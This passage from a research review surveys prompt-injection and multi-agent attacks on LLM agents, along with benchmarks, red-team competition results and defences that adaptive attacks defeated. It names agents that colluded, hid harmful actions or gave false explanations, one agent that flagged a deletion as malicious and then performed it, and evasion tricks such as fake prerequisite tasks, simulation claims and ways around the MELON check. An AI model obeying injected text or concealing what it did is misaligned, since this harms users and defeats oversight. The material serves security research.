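|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 25.3% | 18.7% | 4.5% |
| Star with links between neighbours | 23.6% | 15.0% | 2.6% |
| Star | 23.2% | 16.4% | 2.2% |
| Circle | 17.0% | 12.8% | 3.3% |
| Tree | 15.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Chain | 13.0% | 11.5% | 2.2% |

For Llama and DeepSeek, the team connected in a chain leaked least and the fully connected team leaked most. The GPT-4o figures are too low and too variable to give a reliable ranking. Most leaks happened in the first few rounds and involved dates or places. Social security numbers and similar identifiers hardly ever leaked.

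Arranging agents in a chain protects personal details in MAMA, but AiTM exploits this arrangement most easily. The results differ because MAMA measures leaks of personal details, while AiTM measures changes to the team's answer. Messages in AiTM's chain travel in one direction, so the agents after the victim can't check what they receive against another source. The attacker can also rewrite everything the victim reads.

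In MAMA, the attacker can only get a secret by asking for it. Messages in a chain travel both ways, but a secret held at one end has to pass through every agent between it and the attacker, and any of them may leave it out. In a six-agent chain using Llama, with the document held by the agent at one end, leakage was 21.8% when the attacker was next to that agent. It roughly halved with each additional step, reaching 1.3% at the far end. An attacker next to the secret did about as well in a chain as in a fully connected team, so the low average leakage in chains comes from the distance between agents.

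Liu, Cao and colleagues recommend sparse or hierarchical connections between agents, which makes sense for keeping secrets. A developer more worried about false answers might want denser connections, so that the last agent can consult several sources.

### Corrupted votes and debates

Suppose five agents vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is independently right 80% of the time. The majority is right 94% of the time. If an attacker makes one agent always vote for the wrong answer, the majority's accuracy falls to 82%. With two corrupted agents, it falls to 51%, well below the 80% accuracy of a single uncorrupted agent.

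This assumes a corrupted agent controls only its own vote, but in a debate it can also persuade the others. The fully connected teams in the AiTM tests were debates in which a separate model read all the messages and chose the answer. The attacker's success rate rose from 13.6% with the least persuasive prompt to 43.9% with the most persuasive one. Voting is also less useful if all the agents use the same model and read the same hostile document, since they may all make the same mistake.

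Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, tested corrupted agents along with more familiar attacks. Their benchmark has 300 adversarial tasks, ten for each of six attacks in five fields such as finance and healthcare. Every team has four agents, and the tools are simulated. A language model and checks on tool calls determine whether an attack succeeded. The table gives averages over ten models for three arrangements in AutoGen:

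| Attack | Orchestrator | Fixed turns | Agents choose who goes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile instruction in the user's request | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| False claim of authority in the request | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Hostile instruction in what the agents read | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| One agent gives false or meaningless output | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Agents collude | 4% | 13% | 3% |
| Agents contradict each other | 10% | 23% | 14% |

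A single disruptive agent was more effective than agents working together. Collusion rates were low partly because the scoring required both agents to succeed, and in several cases one agent completed its harmful task but its partner failed. An orchestrator halved the success rate of hostile instructions contained in material the agents read, but made little difference when the instructions came from the user.

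In one run, an agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as possibly malicious and then deleted them.

### Are several agents safer than one?

Developers sometimes argue that several agents are safer because they can check each other's work, and the experiments give this some support. Discussion roughly halved AiTM's success at forcing wrong answers when the attacker targeted an early speaker, and ChatDev's fixed phases stopped some attacks completely. In MAMA, larger teams leaked slightly less overall.

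Many of these tests, including TAMAS, compare one team with another, so they can't show whether a team is safer than a single agent. Naik and colleagues did make that comparison, and their results show that adding an agent doesn't reliably add protection. The attacker's text contained instructions to copy private data into the public table. GPT-4.1 leaked once every 167 to 250 queries when the database agent worked alone, but once every 42 to 63 with an orchestrator. Claude Sonnet 4 leaked only with the orchestrator, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked slightly less often with it.

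An additional agent is more likely to help if it can see the original material and can stop an action. The orchestrator in the mixed team could stop actions, but it saw only a paraphrase. An agent that reads the original may be exposed to the same hostile text, so using a different model or an ordinary program for the check could make a shared failure less likely.

All the success and leakage rates in this section come from simulations or from systems the researchers ran themselves, mostly with models that newer ones have since replaced. Even MetaGPT and ChatDev, which developers built for practical use, were working on test problems. This evidence is enough to show that the mechanisms work and to compare arrangements under fixed conditions, but not to estimate $R$ for agents in ordinary use. $R$ depends on how many other agents each one contacts, and the researchers chose the pattern of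 contact in the simulations.

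## How often attacks succeed

An attack success rate means little without the test conditions. A 5% rate may come from outsiders who had to guess what the agent was doing or from experts who could see its whole conversation. It may be the share of all attempts that succeeded, or the share of cases in which at least one of a hundred attempts did.

### What a test contains

A test of an agent's security needs a legitimate task, a place where hostile text can enter, a goal for the attacker, and a way to check what happened. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combined these in a test environment that researchers still use. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging program Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. Each has tools for the agent and a stored state, such as the contents of an inbox and calendar.

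AgentDojo puts an attacker's text somewhere the agent has to look to complete the user's task, runs the agent, and then inspects the resulting state. In one workspace task, the user asks how many appointments they have on a certain day, while the attacker might want the agent to email a security code to the attacker's address. The attack succeeds if the code has been sent there. An ordinary program makes this check, because text that hijacks the agent could also hijack a language model acting as judge.

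Pairing every user task with every attacker's goal in the same environment gives the security cases:

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Debenedetti and colleagues report three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of those cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. An agent that did nothing would score 0% on the last measure, so a low rate is good only if the agent also remains useful.

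The best models of 2024 completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. The main attack was a message claiming that another task had to be done first. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded in 47.7% of cases when it addressed both the model and the user by name, in 45.8% when it used no names, and in only about 23% when it got either name wrong. An attacker who doesn't know the names may therefore do better to leave them out than to guess.

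Success rates differed widely from this average across tasks. In Slack, where the attacker controlled much of what the tools returned, 92% of the attacks on GPT-4o succeeded. One travel attack never succeeded because it required the agent both to book an expensive hotel and to email the user's personal details, and the agent often did only one of the two. Workspace cases make up 38% of the total and Slack cases 17%, so a different mix of tasks would have given the same model a different average.

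More capable models were easier to attack in these tests. Debenedetti and colleagues think this is because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried it. Like most tests, AgentDojo also doesn't test whether an attacker could get the agent to retrieve the hostile text.

InjecAgent is a simpler benchmark. It gives the model one hostile tool result directly and doesn't require it to plan a task or choose which tools to call, according to Debenedetti and colleagues. Agent Security Bench covers a wider range of attacks and defences for agents with tools, but it doesn't include programming agents or agents that operate a screen, according to a comparison by Dziemian and colleagues.

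AgentDojo has grown since 2024. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes more than 900 combinations of tasks and attacks. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses AgentDojo to compare 13 models on two attack surfaces and examines whether they rank the same on both. Two studies that report an AgentDojo score may therefore have used different cases as well as different attacks.

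### The 2025 Agent Red Teaming competition

A benchmark's attacks are limited by the skill of the people who wrote them. A public competition with prizes brings in many more attackers, who can see what fails and try something else. Gray Swan AI, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran such a competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, for prizes worth $171,800. The sponsors included the UK government's AI Security Institute and several of the companies whose models were tested.

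Participants tried to make an agent break a policy it had been given. In one scenario, a user tries to obtain another patient's medical records. In another, a 14-year-old user tries to make a shopping assistant buy a gun, even though the assistant has the user's age. They could attack directly in the chat or indirectly, through data such as a log file. An automated judge scored each submission, and human experts could review appeals.

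They succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model broke its policy in every scenario at least once. These are the average success rates:

| Type of violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Adopting a forbidden objective | 7.0% | Not reported | 7.0% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
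| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All types | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones overall, and almost nine times as often when the goal was to cause a prohibited action. That fits the earlier finding that models can mistake text in a tool result for their user's words. But the competition didn't pair each direct attack with an indirect one on the same task, so some of the gap may come from differences between scenarios.

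The overall rate of 12.7% also depends on how the organisers counted. They define it as successes divided by user sessions, while dividing the 62,000 successes by the 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4%. Sessions containing several attempts would explain much of the difference.

After the competition, the organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their policies in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, most models came close to 100%, and nearly all models broke their policies in most scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts. These attacks had all already worked on some model, so an attacker starting from nothing would normally need more attempts. However, the attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been part of the competition.

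More capable models were slightly harder to attack on average, but the correlation was too weak to be useful for predicting how secure a model is. For instance, o3-mini and o4-mini scored similarly on a test of scientific knowledge but had very different attack success rates. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o but not correspondingly more secure. Longer reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly harder to attack and made almost no difference for o3-mini.

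### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan AI's next competition, which Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026, tested only indirect injection. The newsletter example comes from this competition. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these scenarios, 18 gave the agent tools such as email or a shop, 15 were programming jobs, and 8 required it to operate a screen. The published rates leave out four scenarios from a trial round.

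An attack counted as successful only if the agent did what the attacker wanted and, in nearly all scenarios, did not reveal it. The agent's final reply could not mention the hostile text or express suspicion, and in some scenarios it had to give a false explanation. This makes the test stricter and closer to what an attacker needs, since an owner who reads "I have marked the contract email as read" can mark it as unread.

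Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2% of the total. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate at 0.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest at 8.5%. Participants found at least one successful attack against Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37.

The concealment rule lowered these rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those cases also passed the check on its reply. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% of such cases passed, so its overall rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. When the action is irreversible, such as sending a file to a stranger, how often the agent takes it matters more than how often it also passes the check.

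Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents with tools, 3.1% against screen-operating agents and 2.5% against programming agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the programming scenarios resembled the models' safety training more closely because they came from transcripts of real work. If so, less realistic tests may make agents look more vulnerable than they are.

As in 2025, a model's capability explained little of the variation in attack success rates. The correlation between a model's score on difficult science questions and its attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily be chance with 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the questions, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. Robustness varied more with which company had trained the model.

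### Attacks that work on several models

An attacker may not know which model an agent uses, so it matters whether an attack on one model works on others. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. These attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, and 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5.

Attacks transferred much better from strong models to weak ones than in the other direction. Participants had found 44 of these attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, and they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks found on Qwen worked on Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that practising on a weak open model would help an attacker little against the strongest commercial ones.

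Dziemian and colleagues conclude that attacks on strong models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that only the best-written attacks succeed against a hard target. Both could be true, and 44 attacks, some of which may be variations on one idea, are too few to distinguish between them.

One attack template, which told the agent that everything around it was a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. All 63 successful versions came from the same participant, and the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the competition's activity. The success rates therefore mostly reflect what a few dozen skilled people could do.

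Those people also knew the conversation and the target action in advance, and the organisers switched off the filters that some companies put around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That holds for an attacker with similar skill and less information, but a more skilled attacker, or one who can adapt to the agent's replies over several turns, might succeed more often.

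### Why the two competitions don't show a trend

Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time in 2025. In the later competition, their success rate varied by model but was at most 8.5%. This difference alone does not show that agents became several times safer within a year.

But almost everything else changed too. The later competition had different scenarios, participants, prizes and models, and its attacks had to stay hidden. It measured success per attempt rather than per user session. In both competitions, people chose which models and scenarios to attack, so the average success rate can rise because many of them reuse a trick on an easy target.

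Even a single model's scores can differ widely between tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks, in which a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. That is about nine times its rate in the competition, which also counted every participant's failed experiments.

Comparing two models on the same attacks is better evidence of progress. In the replay by Dziemian and colleagues, the attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older model, since 344 of the attacks were chosen because they had already worked on it. But even if all 344 had worked on it again, the other attacks would still have worked about 37% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at most 18% of the time on Gemini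 3 Pro. So Google's newer model did resist these attacks better, but this doesn't show whether it would resist new attacks equally well.

### When the attacker can try again

The sender of the newsletter can send another one next week with different wording. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

$$P_n = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

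If each attempt is independent, an attack that succeeds 0.5% of the time, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5, has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 92% chance in 500. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, the chance is about 59% in ten attempts.

Attempts are probably not independent, though. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had already worked on Claude and GPT models, at least half of them worked again on the same model. If attempts were independent, the repeats would have succeeded about as rarely as attempts in general did on these models. The outcome evidently depends a great deal on the particular text and task, so an attacker who sends one failed message 100 times is much less likely to succeed than one who sends 100 different messages.

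Published results for several attempts provide a check on the formula. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from the benchmark The Decoder describes. VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen without extra safeguards, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for the two later models.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
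|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, on screen | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula is roughly right for a few attempts and much too high for many. (Rounding in the single-attempt rates accounts for part of the gap in the last two rows.) This is what one would expect if some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Suppose there are $m$ tasks, and an attempt on task $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, with an average of $\bar p$. Then

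$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[1-(1-p_i)^n\big] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^n$$

After enough attempts, the attacker has succeeded at all the easy tasks, and further attempts on the hard ones fail. For example, if each attempt succeeded 7.5% of the time on 63% of tasks and never on the other 37%, the average success rate would be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100, almost exactly the measured figures for Claude Opus 4.5. Uneven difficulty alone could therefore account for the gap, though this doesn't prove that 37% of the tasks were safe, since other mixtures would fit about as well.

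But attackers also learn from failure, which can raise their success rate. In the competition, successes against some models rose sharply once participants discovered a template that worked widely. An attacker who gets no feedback, such as a stranger who never finds out what the assistant did with the newsletter, can't improve this way.

An attacker may also try many victims instead of one victim many times. If the same email reaches 10,000 assistants and each has a 0.5% chance of obeying it, the average number of successes is 50, whether or not the assistants' responses are independent. The actual number could be far from 50, though, because the assistants may nearly all obey the email or nearly all ignore it.

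### What developers report for newer models

Developers now publish some of these results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In July 2026, Anthropic reported how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts on a new benchmark of indirect injections. Schneier on Security quotes the following rates:

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
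| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that work widely. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI security. It replaced the benchmark from the 2025 competition, on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that model's attack success rate on the old benchmark as 0.1% for one attempt and nearly zero even for 100.

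Outside partners make the comparison more credible than a purely internal test. Still, Anthropic helped build the benchmark and published the results, and its models took the first four places. The attacks also come from a fixed set, and a model can learn to resist familiar kinds of attack while remaining vulnerable to an attacker who studies it.

On the fixed set, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time. According to VentureBeat, an automated attacker that adapts to its target succeeded in 7.0% of single attempts when the same model worked as a programming agent without extra safeguards. The tasks were different, so adaptation doesn't explain the whole fourteenfold gap, but the gap does mean that the lower figure should not be taken as the model's general failure rate.

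Success rates also depend on the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted programming environment failed, while 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the model operated a computer through its screen. A company that uses the model to write programs would need a different figure from the system card than one that uses it to browse.

Anthropic's strongest result is in browsing, where no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If these scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a browsing agent will meet, zero successes in 129 would make a true success rate above about 2.3% unlikely. But testers design scenarios using what they already know, so the sample could miss new types of attack.

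OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts, up from 96.23%, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The model resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override the developer's instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on the previous generation also succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content than when they were direct.

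OpenAI's internal test used attacks produced by GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also trains its models against. The test may therefore favour models trained this way. The figure of 0.21% is almost the same as the 0.2% for Claude Opus 5, but the attacks and scenarios were different, so the two models aren't necessarily equally secure.

These results are good evidence that the leading models resist known injections much better than those of 2024 did. They are weaker evidence that the models can resist determined attackers, who can target the tasks where a model is least protected and keep changing their approach.

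### What attackers are doing in the field

None of these tests measures how often people attack agents in ordinary use. The public web is the easiest place to look for such attacks. In *AI threats in the wild*, Google (2026) searched several of Common Crawl's monthly snapshots of the web, which contain 2 to 3 billion pages each. Software searched for common injection phrases, Google's Gemini model classified the intent of each match, and people reviewed the results.

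Many of the injections were pranks, such as hidden instructions to change an assistant's tone. Others gave harmless guidance on how to summarise the page, promoted a business, or tried to keep AI systems away. One led agents to a page that never stops loading. Google found only a small number that tried to steal data, and some that told the agent to delete all files on the user's computer. It judged these crude and unlikely to work.

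Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the counts, so the rise could be a few dozen pages or thousands. Two dates are also too few to show whether the rise was a lasting trend.

The injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected are similar. 54 templates account for 95% of them. The most common template, at nearly a quarter of the total, tells an AI system to return random numbers. This might annoy a company that collects web pages, but it wouldn't make the attacker any money.

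Criminals could make attacks more common by selling ready-made tools, as they already do for other kinds of fraud. Google saw little sign of this. It found no significant use of the data-stealing prompts that security researchers published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet turned that research into something they could use at scale. The closest example was one elaborate injection promoting a business, which seemed to come from an automated marketing program.

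Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because agents are now capable enough to be worth attacking and attackers can use agents to automate their own work. This forecast is plausible, since the hostile skills and instruction files described earlier suggest that some attackers have already moved beyond web pages.

A scan of Common Crawl also misses most social media and anything behind a login, and nobody outside the companies concerned can search private inboxes, calendars and shared documents. An attacker who wanted to rob a particular person would probably send an email, as researchers did when they attacked Microsoft's and Manus's assistants.

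### Attempts, successes and losses

A hostile sentence on a web page becomes an attempted attack only when an agent reads it. Even a successful attack may do the victim little or no harm. If instructions in a newsletter make an assistant hide a message about a contract, but the other party also telephones, the attack has succeeded and the assistant's owner has lost only a little time.

For a given period, let $N$ be the number of times that agents read hostile text, $p$ the share of those times that the attack succeeds, and $L$ the average loss from a success. The expected total loss is then

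$$N \times p \times L$$

Benchmarks and competitions estimate $p$, usually under conditions that favour the attacker. Web scans roughly estimate how much hostile text agents could read. That amount is related to $N$ but can't replace it, because a page that no agent visits adds nothing to $N$, so a thousand injections on abandoned websites may matter less than one in a popular product's reviews.

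Dziemian and colleagues point out that even a low success rate is a meaningful risk when agents process thousands of outside documents a day. That is true if enough of the documents are hostile. If 0.5% of attacks succeed, an agent that reads 5,000 documents a day would suffer a successful attack about once every 4,000 days when one document in 100,000 is hostile, and about once every four days when one in 100 is.

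The average loss $L$ is even harder to estimate, because one stolen login key could do more damage than thousands of hidden emails. Victims may also never learn they were attacked. The competition's participants got agents to do harm and hide it thousands of times, so a low number of reported victims is weaker evidence of safety than a low number of reported burglaries would be.

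## Defences and how they hold against adaptive attackers

A developer can try to stop the newsletter attack in four ways. The developer can train the model to ignore instructions in emails. A filter can check the newsletter before the model reads it, or check the tool call before it reaches the mail server. The software can prevent the assistant from marking messages as read, or it can ask the owner before each change to the mailbox. All of these defences have drawbacks and let some attacks through. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences against prompt injection and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once.

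### Teaching the model whose instructions count

Developers can train a model to rank its sources of instruction, an approach known as the instruction hierarchy. For each training example, they take an ordinary task and plant a hostile command in a tool result. Let $U = 1$ if the agent completes the user's task, and $A = 1$ if it carries out the attacker's. A simple reward is

$$r = U\,(1 - A)$$

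so the agent earns a point only if it does its job and ignores the command. Other methods need no reward. StruQ has the model copy the actions it took on a clean version of the same task, and Meta-SecAlign trains it to prefer responses that serve the user over hijacked ones.

Defences that change only the prompt require fewer resources. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it.

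All these methods leave the decision to the model, which can still treat a stranger's text as its user's. They also do little about hostile text that has real authority, such as a skill the owner installed, or about a forged sender name, which isn't an instruction.

Training can also make an agent less useful. The reward above is zero whether the agent obeys the attacker or gives up halfway through the user's task, so it doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes. In *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), training Llama-3.1-8B with this reward on one set of attacks reduced the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 40.2% to 29.9%. Training it to copy clean actions instead reduced the share to 15.5%.

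### Filters and hidden tests

Most input filters, such as PromptGuard and PIGuard, are small classifiers trained on examples of harmless and hostile text. If the classifier flags an email, the software usually discards it. Output filters check the model's reply or tool call in the same way.

Some detectors rely on something the attacker doesn't know. DataSentinel gives a model the suspect text and tells it to repeat a secret key. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably changed the model's behaviour. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the tool output, rather than the user's request, probably prompted the call.

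Classifiers have trouble detecting hostile text that reads like ordinary business. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past one with a made-up company policy that required deleting a file whenever a meeting was rescheduled. The forged records described earlier escape detection for a similar reason.

Discarding whole documents also means the agent completes fewer of its users' tasks. In one test by He and colleagues, PromptGuard let through only 0.24% of attacks on the small model Qwen3-4B, but the agent completed just 16.2% of users' tasks. Without the filter, it completed 31.9% but followed 46.2% of the attacks.

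Adding more filters helps less than one might expect, because an attacker can look for text that fools all of them at once. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their misses were independent, but they aren't independent when the attacker targets both. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of filters too, though they still recommend filters as a cheap way to block unsophisticated attacks.

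### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test uses attacks written before the defence existed, or at least without regard to it. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the defended agent responds and keeps changing the text. Let $s(i, x) = 1$ if text $x$ succeeds on task $i$ against the defended agent. With $m$ tasks, the two tests measure

$$\text{fixed ASR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s(i, x_i), \qquad \text{adaptive ASR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{x \in X_i} s(i, x)$$

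where $x_i$ is the prepared text for task $i$ and $X_i$ is the set of texts the attacker tries. As long as $X_i$ includes $x_i$, the adaptive rate can't be lower. How much higher it gets depends on how well the attacker searches, so a low adaptive rate may mean either a strong defence or a weak attacker.

The difference can be hard to see from a fixed test alone. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested models against automated attackers over several rounds in 21 scenarios. At most 1% of attacks succeeded on the attacker's first message, which is all that a one-shot test would have measured.

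### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. In the AgentDojo test environment, fixed attacks, which are not adapted to the defence, succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign.

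All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores the agent's response to each, selects the best, and uses them to propose new ones. Four kinds of attacker ran this loop:

- A gradient method used the model's internals to decide which words to swap. It proved unreliable, and the study used it on only one defence.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model had five tries per session to improve its text, with 32 sessions for each case. Training then made the more successful kinds of text more likely.
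- A genetic search kept a collection of promising texts and had a language model write variations on them, guided by another model's criticism.
- More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it read their text.

These are the results of the automated attacks:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; prompt sandwiching | Changes the prompt | Over 95% for each |
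| RPO | Adds an optimised prompt against jailbreaks | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injection | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model against injection | 96% |
| Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Filters text | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Uses a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
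| MELON | Runs the agent twice | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Many successful attack texts presented the attacker's task as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the agent still treats the attacker's task as part of that request. An attacker who knew how MELON worked told the agent to ignore the hostile instructions whenever its job was only to summarise, so MELON's second run, which only involves summarising, showed no sign of the attack.

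The human competitors beat all 40 challenges they faced. On a subset where they could be compared with the automated search, they succeeded every time and the search succeeded 69% of the time. These results compare the combined efforts of hundreds of people with one program, so they don't show that a typical person would do better.

The study measures whether a defence can fail, not how much effort that takes. Its attackers had plenty of computing power and, when attacking filters, saw the classifier's confidence score after each try. The sender of a newsletter wouldn't get this feedback from the owner's assistant. But a sender who knows which product the owner uses could open an account, practise on their own copy of the assistant, and send only the version that worked. This makes the assumption of repeated feedback more realistic than it first appears.

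The rates also come from different benchmarks and models, so PIGuard isn't necessarily the best of the 12. Still, they show that developers could learn very little about these defences from low scores on fixed attacks.

Seven months earlier, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had reported much the same result for agents specifically, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025). Geng, Yin and colleagues also note in *PIArena* (2026) that many defences first reported as effective later turned out to have limited robustness.

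### Why more training attacks can give a weaker defence

The obvious defence is to train the model on attacks that an adaptive attacker has found. Developers such as OpenAI and Google already do this by running an automated attacker against their own agent and training the agent to resist the texts that work. A study by He and colleagues tested whether a more successful attacker produces a better defence.

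They compared two attackers that learn by reinforcement. One was RL-Hammer, from Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, and the other came from Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*. On 560 practice tasks with Qwen3-4B, PISmith found a working attack for 68.8% of the tasks and RL-Hammer for 33.4%. He and colleagues trained models on each collection, then tested them with three attacks the models had not seen. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best, and includes a third collection from their own attacker, PIPETTE:

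| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying clean actions | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying clean actions | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Number of attacks collected, Qwen3-4B | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
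| Number of attacks collected, Llama-3.1-8B | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |

PISmith's larger attack collections gave a weaker defence in three of the four tests. But each test had only 40 tasks, so one task is worth 2.5 percentage points. The difference is 8 tasks in the first row and only one or two in the others, and the two Llama collections were almost the same size. The pattern therefore depends mostly on a single comparison, though that is enough to show that more attacks don't guarantee a better defence.

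The likely reason is that the attacker repeats itself. Once it finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns the most reward by using it everywhere. Both older tools encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording, so an attacker can score well by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences. The agent therefore trains on thousands of versions of a few tricks.

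PIPETTE tries to reward new tricks instead. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers, and an embedding model turns the description into a vector $x$. The method then learns a dictionary $D$ of 32 basic techniques and represents each attack as a combination of a few of them:

$$x \approx D\gamma, \qquad \text{with most entries of } \gamma \text{ equal to zero}$$

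Another model scores how fully the known techniques explain a new attack, from $E = 0$ for not at all to $E = 1$ for completely. Besides the ordinary reward for success, the attacker receives

$$A\,(1 - E)$$

where $A = 1$ if the attack works. A reworded old trick has $E$ near 1 and earns almost nothing extra. The method rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps, so a new trick soon becomes an old one.

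He and colleagues also used the score to check their explanation, by measuring how well the techniques in each collection explained an unseen set of attacks. For RL-Hammer, the score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, while for PIPETTE it reached about 0.60. This fits their explanation, but nobody has compared the scoring model's judgements with human judgements, and He and colleagues don't claim repetition is the only cause.

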